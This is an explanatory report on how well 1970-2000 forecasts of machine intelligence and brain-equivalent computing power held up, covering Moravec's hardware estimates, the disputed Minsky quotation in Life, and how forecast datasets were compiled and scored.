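# The track record of machine intelligence predictions made between 1970 and 2000

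## What was predicted and how a forecast is judged

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to build machines able to do what people do with their minds, such as understanding language, reasoning and learning. People have been predicting when it will succeed since the field began in the 1950s. Forecasts made between 1970 and 2000 came from roboticists, mathematicians, futurists and journalists, and enough of the predicted dates have now passed to check them against events.

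These writers cared most about human-level machine intelligence, meaning a machine that can do all the intellectual tasks a typical person can. Few of them used that phrase. Some wrote of "human equivalence", and others of an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass everybody, which is much harder to achieve.

### Three kinds of prediction

Some forecasters predicted the date of hardware parity, the point at which a computer performs as many operations per second as the forecaster estimates the brain does. In May 1976, Hans Moravec, then a student working on robot vision, estimated in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* that existing computers were a million times too slow and that the electronics industry could close the gap in a decade.

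Others thought the main obstacle was software, because someone had to work out what intelligence is before anyone could program it. John McCarthy, a founder of AI and Moravec's adviser, held this view. He answered Moravec's essay within the month in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (McCarthy, 1976), doubting that current ideas would be enough even on machines a billion times more powerful. He also thought that existing computers could reach human level if programmed well enough. A year later he told a reporter that the job needed conceptual breakthroughs and would take "five to 500 years".

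The remaining predictions concern self-designing machines and stem from an argument by the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The best-known date for it comes from the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who wrote in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

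These predictions depend on one another. Vinge based his date range largely on the trend in computer hardware. He expected the software to take so many false starts that thinking machines would arrive only once computers were much faster than the brain. An error in his estimate of the brain's speed, or of the years of programming still needed, would shift his date range.

### The field from 1956 to 2000

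AI took its name and its first agenda from a 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College, which the Rockefeller Foundation funded with $7,500. John McCarthy and his co-organisers, among them Marvin Minsky and Claude Shannon, based it on the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had already written a program that proved theorems in logic. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) recounts how large sums followed after the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) set up a computing office in 1962 and began to finance a few university laboratories.

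Simon forecast in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many such statements to their original texts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, places the peak of the hype about AI between 1956 and 1973, but thinks later writers exaggerate it. Shannon, for example, was more cautious, saying in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came.

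Funders then lost patience. In the United States, the Mansfield Amendment of 1969 required the Defense Department to support only research with direct military use. In Britain, the Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician from outside the field, for an independent opinion. After two months of reading and correspondence, he gave some credit in the *Lighthill Report* (1973) to automation and to computer models of the nervous system, but found the work meant to join them, chiefly the building of general-purpose robots, even more disappointing. British support for basic AI research stayed weak for almost a decade. Moravec later partly blamed his colleagues, who he said had got caught in "a web of increasing exaggeration" in their promises to ARPA (quoted in Technology's Stories).

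Historians disagree about how bad the 1970s were for AI. Many popular accounts describe a first "AI winter" from 1974 to 1980. The historian Thomas Haigh rejects this in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (2023), noting that membership of the main American interest group for AI researchers rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978. According to the National Research Council, ARPA's funding for the leading laboratories barely fell, although it came with more demands for tangible results. Experts did become less willing to name dates. Muehlhauser found few after about 1973 who discussed human-level machines as a medium-term prospect, and the collection of published forecasts he examined has only three from 1971 to 1992, two of them by Moravec.

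Enthusiasm in the early 1980s focused more narrowly on expert systems, programs that store a specialist's knowledge as rules and apply them to cases. The showpiece was XCON, which configured customers' orders at the computer maker DEC. It started with 480 rules, and DEC boasted that it and a related system saved more than $40 million a year. Japan announced a ten-year "Fifth Generation" computer project in 1981. DARPA responded in 1983 with the Strategic Computing programme, which was planned to cost $1 billion over ten years. Its goals included a self-driving army vehicle.

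Some older researchers had seen this before. At a conference panel in 1984, Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case for the next five years: the vehicles fail to roll, the start-ups fail, the Japanese government gives up, and nobody can get money for anything connected with AI. He said some colleagues called this the "AI winter", but he thought it unlikely. Haigh (2024), in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, judges that by the end of the decade it was happening much as McDermott had outlined. DARPA dropped the vehicle at the end of 1987. Companies found that systems meant to replace experts needed new experts to maintain them, and by 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff doing this work.

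Research continued through the AI winter, often under other names. Over some twenty years, researchers' computers had become far cheaper but no faster. According to Moravec (2004), *Robot Predictions Evolution*, they ran at about 1 MIPS (million instructions per second) until around 1990, and expensive workstations reached 100 MIPS by the mid-1990s. Robots began to drive long distances. In 1997, a program with a 23,000-word vocabulary could take dictation in continuous speech on an ordinary personal computer, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, thirty years after Simon's deadline. Also in the 1990s, a new circle of futurists, many of whom knew one another through internet mailing lists, began predicting when human-level AI would arrive.

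### What makes a forecast scorable

A forecast can be marked right or wrong only if it gives a date, a checkable event, and the forecaster's level of confidence. Predictions from this period often lack at least one of these.

A forecast's date can be tested only if it rules something out. McCarthy's range of five to 500 years ran from 1982 to 2477, so it cannot be proved wrong before 2477. Moravec's forecast of a decade was much narrower, but he wrote only that the gap *could* close in that time. He explained in 2004 that he had been imagining an effort on the scale of the Apollo moon programme, costing a few billion dollars. Nobody mounted one, so the passing of 1986 did not test the engineering estimate behind his date.

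A forecast is hard to judge when the event it predicts is vaguely defined. People can disagree about whether even a concrete-looking goal has been met, so they can certainly disagree about "human intelligence". In 1971 ARPA committed $3 million a year for five years to a computer system that would understand continuous speech. Its advisers set a target vocabulary of 1,000 words, but the system had to cope with only a few speakers, little background noise and a narrow subject. At the end of the programme HARPY, a system from Carnegie Mellon University, came close to the target and may have passed it. But nobody had settled the details of the tests at the start, and the agency's managers and the researchers quarrelled over the result. Some concluded that the programme had failed, and ARPA cancelled the planned second phase. When the agency returned to speech research in 1984, it first agreed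 the evaluation methods with the researchers.

Forecasters most often left out how confident they were. In 1972 a survey asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. Muehlhauser notes that it seems not to have asked how sure they were. It also accepted the answer "more than 50 years", which has no end date and which 42% of them chose. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine was "more probable than not" within the twentieth century, which means a probability above 50%. Vinge's "surprised" is harder to convert, since it might mean 10% or 30%.

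There are two standard ways to judge forecasts that give probabilities. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If forecasts are well calibrated, events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. The Brier score measures the size of the errors. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and always saying 50% scores 0.25.

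Suppose Anna and Ben each make the same ten predictions and seven come true. Anna gave each one a 70% chance, so she is perfectly calibrated. Each success adds (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 to her total and each failure adds (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49, so her Brier score is (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.21, where lower is better. Ben gave each one 95%. His successes add almost nothing, but each failure adds 0.9025, and he scores about 0.27. That is worse than the 0.25 he would have scored by saying 50% every time. Anna's score is only a little better than 0.25 because she could not tell which seven would come true. A forecaster who gave those seven 90% and the other three 10% would score 0.01.

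One outcome is very little evidence of a forecaster's calibration. McDermott called the AI winter unlikely and it came, but events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten. Judging him as a forecaster would require many such predictions with numerical probabilities.

Judging a forecast also depends on whether its deadline has passed. Good's ultraintelligent machine did not appear by the end of 2000, so his prediction missed. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) claimed that superhuman AI would come within the first third of the 21st century, so that prediction is still open. Vinge expected the change between 2005 and 2030. He was right that it would not happen before 2005, but the later date can't be judged yet. He stood by both dates in *The Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2010). Open questions are normal in forecasting. In a set of AI forecasts that Open Philanthropy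 commissioned in 2019, 69 of 111 questions had an answer by June 2023, according to *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023).

### The yardstick of December 2026

By December 2026 the strongest AI models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, could work as agents with little help and often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* shows that a year earlier the best models still failed about a fifth of a standard test made up of real software faults. In September 2026, according to Live Science, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, followed in November. A securities filing that Infobae covered in October showed that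 Anthropic's model Claude was writing over 90% of the company's code contributions.

Prominent researchers still placed full human-level intelligence in the future, but close. The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expected it within two to three years. He placed it in the future partly because he defines it as the full range of human cognitive abilities, which extends beyond brilliance in mathematics and programming. He has proposed testing whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity. A proof by a model that has read the modern literature does not meet that test. People also still directed most of the work, even in the laboratories that build the models. Anthropic estimated in September that Claude had led 26% of its research and development in August, under human supervision.

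A prediction of full human-level machine intelligence therefore counts as a miss if it was due before 2026 and is open if it was due later. Predictions for 2026 itself have a few weeks left. Someone who thinks the models of late 2026 already qualify would move the boundary slightly, but forecasts for 1994 or 2010 would still be misses.

Under this rule, a forecast that human-level machine intelligence would arrive by some date can only be a miss or open, because it has not arrived. The forecasts with the earliest dates become misses first. The lack of hits is therefore guaranteed, and it is not evidence for or against forecasters whose dates are still ahead. Forecasts of hardware parity and of particular skills, such as chess or dictation, can be hits because some of those events have happened.

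## How the predictions were collected and turned into dates

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter compiled the main list of old forecasts for the Singularity Institute, a California non-profit that worked on the dangers of advanced AI and later renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They searched the literature from 1950 onwards and found 257 predictions about AI. In *AI timeline prediction data*, Stuart Armstrong thanks Muehlhauser and the institute for commissioning and paying for the work, so Muehlhauser's 2016 study was partly a check on a collection he had helped to commission.

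### From 257 predictions to 65

Most of the 257 predictions give no date. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, kept the 95 that name a time for a machine with roughly human abilities. The others include conditional forecasts, such as that human-level AI would cause mass unemployment if it were easy to copy and cheap to run. They also include plans, such as scanning a brain and simulating the scan on a computer, and arguments that AI is impossible.

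Even a dated prediction may need interpreting before anyone can check it. The futurist Ray Kurzweil wrote that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, which requires it to pass for a person in conversation. Armstrong and Sotala could use this prediction as written. But when the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber predicted an "Omega point" for 2040, they had to work out from his paper what would count as one. They accepted that a forecaster might disagree with the testable claim they extracted.

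Of the 95 predictions, 62 counted as expert because the forecaster worked in AI, software or a related field. The other 33 came from journalists, writers and amateurs. They include Armstrong's own 2007 prediction that AI would arrive in 2207, which he left in although he no longer stood by it.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies when advanced AI might arrive, then revised the list. Its version, in the *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, has 65 entries. AI Impacts removed the results of some large surveys, which the original list had counted as single predictions, with the same weight as one person's remark. Survey respondents may hold different views from people who publish forecasts, since respondents are picked by someone else and forecasters have usually chosen to speak.

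AI Impacts also removed entries that were not about general AI, and duplicates where the same statement had reached the list through different sources. It dropped some data that seemed to have been gathered in a biased way, if it could not correct the bias, and added a few forecasts that Wang and Potter had missed. The deleted entries are on a separate sheet of the file, most with a reason, so that anyone who disagrees can put them back.

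Another rule removed repeat predictions that the same person had made less than ten years apart. I. J. Good, for example, guessed in 1962 that the intelligence explosion would come in 1978. In 1965 he thought an ultraintelligent machine more likely than not within the century, and Muehlhauser found that by 1970 he was writing "c. 1994 ± 10". Counting all three predictions would give Good three times the weight of someone who made one, but keeping only one hides the fact that his date moved 16 years later between 1962 and 1970.

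The cuts did not change the median year, which was 2030 under Armstrong's coding for both the original 95 predictions and the revised list. The mean rose from 2040 to 2046, but a few distant dates strongly affect it. Armstrong's 2207 date alone adds nearly two years to the original mean.

### Turning a sentence into a year

Armstrong coded the list alone. He gave each prediction a single year, which he called its "median" estimate for human-level AI. If the forecaster gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by a certain year, he used that year. If the forecaster gave a range, he used the midpoint, rounded down. Every year he used was either stated in the prediction or the midpoint of a range in it.

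Some forecasters gave a date only for a machine below human level, or only for a superhuman one. Armstrong used these dates unchanged as predictions of human-level AI, because the list had roughly equal numbers of each kind. The errors may cancel out in an average over all 95 predictions, but they remain in the individual entries. For example, Armstrong counted Good's date for an ultraintelligent machine as his date for a human-level one, which Good would presumably have expected sooner.

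Armstrong named two phrases he found hard to code, "within thirty years" and "during this century". Each could describe a range with a midpoint or just a deadline. He decided case by case after reading extracts from the texts. He also published a copy of the list of predictions without his dates and asked other people to code it afresh, setting their criteria in advance and reporting their results whether or not they matched his.

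AI Impacts coded the list differently, giving each statement up to two dates. The "maximum improbable year" (below, the "unlikely year") is the latest year by which the forecaster implies that AI is less likely than not to exist. The "minimum probable year" (below, the "likely year") is the earliest year by which the forecaster implies that AI is more likely than not to exist. For example, "AI will not be here by 2080" gives an unlikely year of 2080 and no likely year, while "AI will arrive in about 2045" gives 2045 for both.

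Vinge's 1993 paper is a good test of the two methods because it includes one of Armstrong's awkward phrases. Vinge wrote that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence "within thirty years", and he also gave a range of 2005 to 2030. The table applies both methods to these statements and to a slightly different wording that Vinge did not use.

| Statement made in 1993 | Armstrong's single year | Unlikely year | Likely year |
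|---|---|---|---|
| "Within thirty years", read as a range | 2008 | none | 2023 |
| "Within thirty years", read as a deadline | 2023 | none | 2023 |
| "In about thirty years" | 2023 | 2023 | 2023 |
| Surprised if before 2005 or after 2030 | 2017 | 2005 | 2030 |

Under Armstrong's rules, the two readings of "within thirty years" are 15 years apart. AI Impacts points out that the gap grows with the length of the forecast. For example, "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" could be dated 50 years apart, although the two speakers probably meant much the same thing.

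A weakness of AI Impacts' method is that the likely year is only an upper limit on the year the person had in mind, which may be much earlier. Someone who remarks that AI will obviously exist before the year 3000 gets a likely year of 3000. Someone who expects AI by 2020, but is asked only whether it will exist in 2060, gets 2060.

Whether Vinge's forecast has failed depends on how it is coded. As of December 2026, a prediction coded as 2008, 2017 or 2023 has failed, and one coded as 2030 is still open. The range is better to score because its two ends give some idea of how confident Vinge was. The "thirty years" sentence also differs slightly in content, since people could have the means to build something before anyone builds it.

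The choice of coding matters less for the collection as a whole. AI Impacts found a median unlikely year of 2033 and a median likely year of 2037, while the median of Armstrong's single dates is 2030. Deleting entries did not change the 2030 median, so the extra three to seven years come from the coding. The two AI Impacts medians also cover different sets of statements, because some statements supply only one of the two dates. All of these figures include forecasts made up to 2012, so they are weak evidence of what people expected between 1970 and 2000.

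### How little there is from 1970 to 2000

AI Impacts' comparison of groups includes only 18 forecasters from before 2000: seven AI researchers, eight futurists and three others. Some of them wrote before 1970. The AI researchers' median likely year was 1988 and the futurists' was 2031, but most of the AI researchers made their forecasts much earlier. With so few people, it is hard to separate the effect of profession from that of the decade.

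Muehlhauser found only three forecasts made between 1971 and 1992. Two were by Moravec, and their dates are disputed. The third was made in 1988 by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three extrapolated the growth of computing power to the point where it would match an estimate of the brain's.

Other researchers may have had opinions that they did not publish. Muehlhauser notes that the vast majority of early AI publications do not discuss how fast the field would move, and he suspects that sceptics had less reason than optimists to write about it. He also came across several forecasts that the list had missed, and expects that a longer search would find many more.

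The 65 entries come from a narrow set of people. Muehlhauser found that 46 of the entries, about 70%, belong to three groups. Five are from the earliest AI scientists, before 1971. Eighteen are from futurists who knew one another through 1990s mailing lists, and 23 are from interviews that the writer Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012, well after the period this report covers.

The list also reflects its makers' contacts. Most of Kruel's interviews appeared on LessWrong, a website that MIRI had created, and one of MIRI's co-founders, Eliezer Yudkowsky, was among the 1990s futurists. Muehlhauser thinks researchers with other contacts, for example in machine learning, might have found quite different forecasts. He therefore advises against drawing strong conclusions from patterns in the data.

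To estimate how unusual the people who publish forecasts are, AI Impacts compared the medians of seven surveys with public statements by similar people. About half of the surveys gave later dates than the statements, in one case by 23 years, and the rest roughly agreed with them. AI Impacts put the overall difference at around a decade, as one would expect if people with surprising views are keener to publish them. However, the categories were rough, and all seven surveys date from 2005 or later. The only survey from the 1970s is the 1972 survey of computer scientists, and AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* finds that its respondents "don't seem especially optimistic", in contrast to the famous quotations of the time.

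### Errors in copying

Wang and Potter assembled much of the list without access to the original texts. Muehlhauser went back to many of those texts and often found that later writers had changed something.

Herbert Simon is often quoted as saying that machines would be able, within twenty years, to do any work a man can do. Muehlhauser dates the line to 1960 and points out that Simon was discussing which jobs people would still hold in 1980. Simon expected people to keep an advantage at handling rough terrain, operating earth-moving equipment and dealing with customers face to face, so Muehlhauser doubts that he was predicting human-level AI. This seems a little generous to Simon, because people could keep a comparative advantage in some jobs even if machines could do every job. But the context does show that Simon's subject was employment.

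John McCarthy's range of "five to 500 years" changed as other people repeated it. In 1977 McCarthy gave it as the time AI would need. A 1978 article applied it to domestic robots. By 1981 Minsky was quoting McCarthy as having said "four to 400 years". The change from 500 to 400 hardly affects scoring, but a prediction about domestic robots is different from one about human-level AI.

### The quotation in *Life*

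The most serious case is a prediction attributed to Marvin Minsky in *Life* magazine on 20 November 1970, in an article about Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach (1970), in *Shaky, the first electronic person*, reported that Minsky had told him "with quiet certitude" that a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" would exist in "from three to eight years", or between 1973 and 1978. The machine would read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. It would then begin to teach itself, reach genius level in a few months, and have incalculable powers a few months after that.

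Darrach wrote that he had checked this timetable with other AI researchers. By his account, many thought it a little wishful, and a common answer was "give us 15 years", but all agreed that such a machine would come. Writers have often used the Minsky quotation as an example of early hype. Armstrong and Sotala cite the article for the view that AI was just around the corner.

Minsky denied having said it. According to Daniel Crevier's 1993 history of AI, which Muehlhauser quotes, Minsky protested vehemently when he saw the words in print and issued a letter denouncing the article. Pamela McCorduck, who wrote an earlier history of the field, mentions a long rebuttal. In an interview published in 1997, Minsky said the quotation was "made up" and that at the time he had shared McCarthy's view that an intelligent system might take anywhere from four to 400 years.

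Bert Raphael, whom Darrach names as one of the heads of the Shakey project, also complained about the article. He told McCorduck that many of the quotations were imaginary or completely out of context, and that the team had been changing computer systems during Darrach's visits and had never demonstrated anything for him. Yet Darrach describes hurrying after the robot as it rolled down a corridor at about four miles an hour, looking into each room until it found a platform with a block on it. The robot then fetched a ramp, drove up it and pushed the block off. If Raphael's account is right, Darrach invented a scene he claimed to have watched, and his quotations deserve little trust.

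Darrach spelled the robot's name "Shaky" throughout and called the mathematician Alan Turing "Ronald", though these slips prove little about the quotation. More seriously, he wrote that with the right equipment and some basic instructions the robot could travel about the moon for months without a signal from earth, collecting rocks and bridging crevices with planks. Crevier says that Shakey could barely get along a straight corridor.

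Shakey was still an important robot. In *Shakey*, Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues (2017) consider it revolutionary because it perceived its surroundings, planned how to reach a goal and carried out the plan. In the table of contents of *Machines Who Think*, McCorduck attributes its public fame to "some scurrilous publicity".

Some evidence supports Darrach. Minsky had written in 1967 that the problem of AI would be substantially solved within a generation. Nobody seems to have produced the rebuttal, and Muehlhauser was still asking in 2016 whether anyone had a copy. Minsky said he had shared McCarthy's caution, but he was recalling this more than 25 years later, and the earliest sign of that caution Muehlhauser could find dates from 1981.

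The timing of Minsky's denial makes it more credible. By Crevier's account, he objected as soon as the article appeared, years before the deadline, so he was not disowning a forecast that had already failed. The prediction also fits badly with another passage of the article, in which Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert have just begun a two-year effort to teach a computer to understand nursery rhymes. Papert tells Darrach that it takes a page of instructions to explain to a machine that Mary did not have her little lamb for lunch. It would be odd to promise a machine that reads Shakespeare within three years while working on that problem. But this passage also depends on Darrach's reporting, so it cannot settle the matter.

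Nobody can now establish what Minsky said, so a scorer should leave the quotation out of his record or list it separately as disputed. In a group of 18 forecasters, one very early date from a founder of the field could noticeably affect the result. A scorer can instead use the 1967 statement, which Minsky wrote himself. "Give us 15 years" is no better, because it has no named speaker and comes from the same reporter. Researchers studying what the public read about AI in 1970 can still use all of this material, since *Life* certainly printed it.

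### How online lists treat the quotation

The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) is an online catalogue of failed and pending forecasts, credited to Patrick Grady on the website The Living Library. Its front page lists 37 records and describes its purpose as "neither ridicule nor vindication". The entry for *Marvin Minsky* gives the *Life* quotation, with an interview in *Life* as the source, a predicted arrival date of 1978 and the status "closed", which Grady uses for forecasts that have failed. Grady blames the failure on the stalling of symbolic AI, which programs machines with explicit rules and symbols. He does not mention that Minsky denied the quotation.

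Grady's rules allow this, since *Methodology & scope* accepts either a primary source or a "widely-cited secondary source" for an entry. A famous misquotation can easily meet that standard because many writers have cited it. Grady invites corrections of misattributed quotations, so the entry could change.

Other entries from the period have problems with their dates. Grady marks Vinge's "within thirty years" as a failure in 2023, although Vinge's range runs to 2030. He dates Simon's sentence about machines doing any work to 1965, with a deadline of 1985, while Muehlhauser dates it to 1960, which gives a deadline of 1980. Grady's entry for Yudkowsky in 1996 has a deadline of 2021, but the passage he quotes, about computers doubling in speed at ever shorter intervals, contains no year.

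The archive is limited to forecasts that failed and forecasts whose date has not come, so nobody can use it to work out how often AI forecasters are right.

Another list, Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026), has 29 forecasts. It presents the *Life* quotation a little better, with a note that Minsky "later disputed" it, although by Crevier's account he did so at once. Keenable includes only one forecast per person and chose Minsky's from *Life*, so the list omits the one he published under his own name in 1967.

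## When computers would match the brain's processing power

Forecasts of when computers would match the brain's processing power are the easiest of the period's predictions to score, because records show how much faster and cheaper computers became. A forecaster can calculate the date from an estimate of how many operations per second the brain performs and a curve of how fast computing gets cheaper.

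Suppose that $1,000 buys a computer a million times slower than a brain. A million is roughly 2^20, so the speed that $1,000 buys must double 20 times to match the brain. That takes 20 years if price-performance (operations per second per dollar) doubles every year, 30 years if it doubles every 18 months, and 40 years if it doubles every two years.

The example also shows which mistakes shift the predicted date most. A forecaster who sets the brain's speed ten times too low is wrong by only 3.3 doublings, or about five years at the 18-month rate. An error in the doubling time is repeated in all twenty doublings. The choice of budget is easy to overlook, but a $10 million machine reaches parity some 13 doublings before a $1,000 one, or twenty years at the same rate.

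### Moravec's million PDP-10s

Moravec came to the question through robot vision. His programs for steering a vehicle by television camera took several minutes to process each picture, while a person's eyes and brain do far more in a tenth of a second. In his 1976 essay he estimated the difference, using the visual system because biologists had already studied parts of it in detail.

The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so Moravec treated each image as a million points, and the eye handles about ten images a second. Thin layers of nerve cells near the retina each perform one simple operation on the image, such as picking out edges. The part of the cortex that deals with vision is about a thousand times as thick as one of those layers. If it does the same amount of computing per unit of thickness, it performs a thousand such operations on every image, or 10,000 a second. The PDP-10,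 the standard computer in AI laboratories, took 160 seconds to perform one of these operations, so by this estimate it was 10,000 × 160 = 1.6 million times too slow to match the visual cortex.

Moravec reduced his estimate by a factor of ten because a program can skip operations that a picture does not need. This left about 100,000 PDP-10s for vision alone. Moravec (1978) later explained in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* that the visual cortex is about a tenth of the brain, so the figure for the whole brain is again about a million.

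He also compared how many different states the brain and the computer could move into each second. He assumed 40 billion neurons, each either firing or not and able to switch a thousand times a second, which makes 40 trillion bits per second. He put the PDP-10's theoretical peak at 27 million bits per second and a more realistic figure at about 10 million. These figures make the brain 1.5 million or 4 million times faster, and he settled on a million, admitting that some of his assumptions were "not unassailable". Since a PDP-10 performed about a million instructions per second, his first estimate of the brain's speed was a trillion (10¹²) instructions per second.

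In 1976 a small processor board with some extra memory cost about $1,000 in quantity, and Moravec thought it somewhat less powerful than a PDP-10. A million dollars would buy a thousand boards, but he needed a million of them, so the price had to fall a thousandfold.

Moravec's chart of transistor prices showed a tenfold fall every five years. At that rate, a thousandfold fall would take 15 years, until 1991. But he had noticed that prices sometimes dropped much faster when a mass market opened, as they had for transistor radios and were doing for pocket calculators. He expected the same for microprocessors as manufacturers put them into washing machines, televisions and cars. So he assumed a hundredfold fall in the first five years and the usual tenfold fall in the next five. On these assumptions, a machine equivalent to the brain would cost $1 million in 1986.

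Computers met the target by 2004. According to Moravec, Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers that year for about $6 million and measured over 10 trillion operations per second, or more than 1.6 trillion per million dollars. His prediction was therefore up to 18 years too early. Adjusted for inflation, the delay was probably a few years shorter, since a million dollars in 1976 bought as much as about $3.3 million in 2004.

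The steep curve explains only five of those years, because the ordinary trend would have given 1991. Most of the rest seems to come from his low starting price. Moravec (1998) recalled in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* that 1 MIPS cost $1,000 in a low-end personal computer in 1990, but in 1976 he had credited a $1,000 machine with nearly that much power. His 1976 price covered only a processor and memory, without a case, a power supply or a disk. It also left out the network to link a million processors, and he expected that network to cost about as much as the processors. After 1990 computers did improve as steeply as he had predicted, and the power of an ordinary machine rose roughly a thousandfold in the following decade.

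Moravec later remembered a price in the billions. His 2004 account mentions "a few billion dollars", but for a draft he wrote in 1974. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, Moravec (1998) also recalled that he had "implausibly" asked for billions in the magazine version of the essay. Yet the 1978 text of that version, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, gives the same price as the 1976 essay, $1 million in ten years. He may have been remembering the cost of starting at once, because a million boards at $1,000 each come to $1 billion. A scorer should use the published figure.

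Even billions of dollars might not have bought a computer that matched the brain's processing power. The Cray-2, one of the fastest computers of the mid-1980s, did about a billion operations per second and sold for more than $10 million, so the thousand needed to reach 10¹² operations per second would have cost over $10 billion. A cheaper machine would have needed a way to make vast numbers of small processors work together, which nobody had then tried on that scale.

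### Two other forecasts from 1978

In *The Endless Frontier*, Moravec repeated the calculation more cautiously. He started with complete supercomputers, which cost $10 million each and were about 100 times as fast as a PDP-10. Ten thousand of them would match a brain, but at $100 billion this was "an offer easily refused". This time he assumed that the usual trend would continue, with the price of computing falling tenfold every five years and so ten-thousandfold in twenty. He calculated that a computer equivalent to the brain would cost $10 million by the start of the 21st century.

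That forecast was right by Moravec's own estimate of the brain's processing power. He reported in 1998 that the biggest supercomputers cost tens of millions of dollars and could do a few million MIPS (a few trillion operations per second), so $10 million bought about 10¹² operations per second. His other forecast in circulation in 1978 used the same brain estimate but was up to 18 years too early.

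His prediction about the cheaper machine in the same essay was less accurate. He thought automatic design of special circuits might bring its price down to a year's salary within twenty years. In 1998 a year's salary bought only a few per cent of the required 10¹² operations per second. By 2008 a $199 AMD graphics card could reach that speed, although a graphics card is more specialised than an ordinary computer.

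Robert Jastrow, who directed NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, wrote in a 1978 *Time* essay, *Toward an Intelligence Beyond Man's*, that computer power had grown tenfold every eight years since 1946. He expected the "compactness and reasoning power" of silicon to begin to match the human brain's in the 1990s, with the sixth generation of computers.

Jastrow gave no figure for the brain's processing power, so nobody can check how he reached his date, but his growth rate is too slow for it. If the brain was a million times faster than a typical computer, as Moravec thought, computers needed six tenfold increases to match it, which at Jastrow's rate of one every eight years would take until 2026. To reach parity by 2000 at that rate, the brain could be only about 560 times as powerful as the computers of 1978. He may have been comparing the brain with the largest computers, or thinking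 mainly of how much circuitry fits into a given space. Jastrow also expected "ultra-intelligent machines" to be working alongside the best human minds by the time of parity, but no such machines existed in the 1990s.

### *Mind Children* and the date of 2010

Moravec recalculated the brain's speed for his book *Mind Children* (1988), once he had a better idea of how much computation it took to imitate the retina. *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) repeats his estimates of a billion operations per second for the retina's detection of edges and motion and 10 trillion (10¹³) for the whole brain. The whole-brain figure was ten times his earlier estimate and equal to the combined speed of ten thousand Cray-2s.

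In the book, Moravec projects that if computing kept getting cheaper at the historical rate, a $10 million supercomputer would have this power before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer would have it by 2030. In later summaries, he raises the second price to $10,000. At the historical rate given in the 1991 paper, a thousandfold every twenty years, a price takes about 27 years to fall from $10 million to $1,000, so a $1,000 machine in 2030 would imply a $10 million one in about 2003.

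Both forecasts came true early. The Virginia Tech cluster passed 10¹³ operations per second for $6 million, about six years before the first deadline. In 2017 Nvidia launched the GeForce GTX 1080 Ti, a graphics card with a peak speed of 11 trillion operations per second, for $699. The card needs a computer around it, and its peak is for 32-bit arithmetic, which is less precise than the 64-bit arithmetic used to rank supercomputers. But the second deadline was still 13 years away.

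People disagree about what else *Mind Children* predicted. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, criticised forecasts that use the brain's computing power to estimate when AI will arrive. Part of the essay is an imaginary conversation in which a character called Moravec presents the book and announces that strong AI will arrive "in 2010 or thereabouts". If the book did predict this, it was wrong.

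The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied under the essay that this was uncharitable and probably a misreading. He quoted the passage about the $10 million and $1,000 machines and thought Moravec's date for transformative AI was roughly 2010 to 2030, with broad error bars. Another reader, Daniel Kokotajlo, pointed to a claim that Moravec's book predicts human-level machines by 2028, because page 68 mentions "human equivalence in 40 years". After skimming the book, Kokotajlo concluded that the forty years referred to the computing power of a personal computer, and that Moravec predicted machines would surpass people in every important way within fifty years.

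The book's first sentence, as quoted in a 1988 Kirkus review, supports Kokotajlo: "I believe that robots with human intelligence will be common within fifty years", which means by 2038. Readers have also taken other dates from the book. One note about it on the cataloguing site LibraryThing says that computers will exceed human intelligence around 2020.

These passages can be reconciled by separating hardware from intelligence. The dates before 2010 and around 2028 to 2030 are for hardware parity at two different prices, and both are hits. The date for robots with human intelligence is 2038, which is still open. The imaginary Moravec of 2021 used a supercomputer's date for the arrival of AI. The real Moravec expected researchers to wait for cheap machines, which weakens the argument that someone who thinks computing power is the main obstacle should expect intelligence soon after the hardware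 exists. He wrote in 1998 that nobody would use a rare twenty-million-dollar computer to make "one ersatz-human" when millions of ordinary humans were available.

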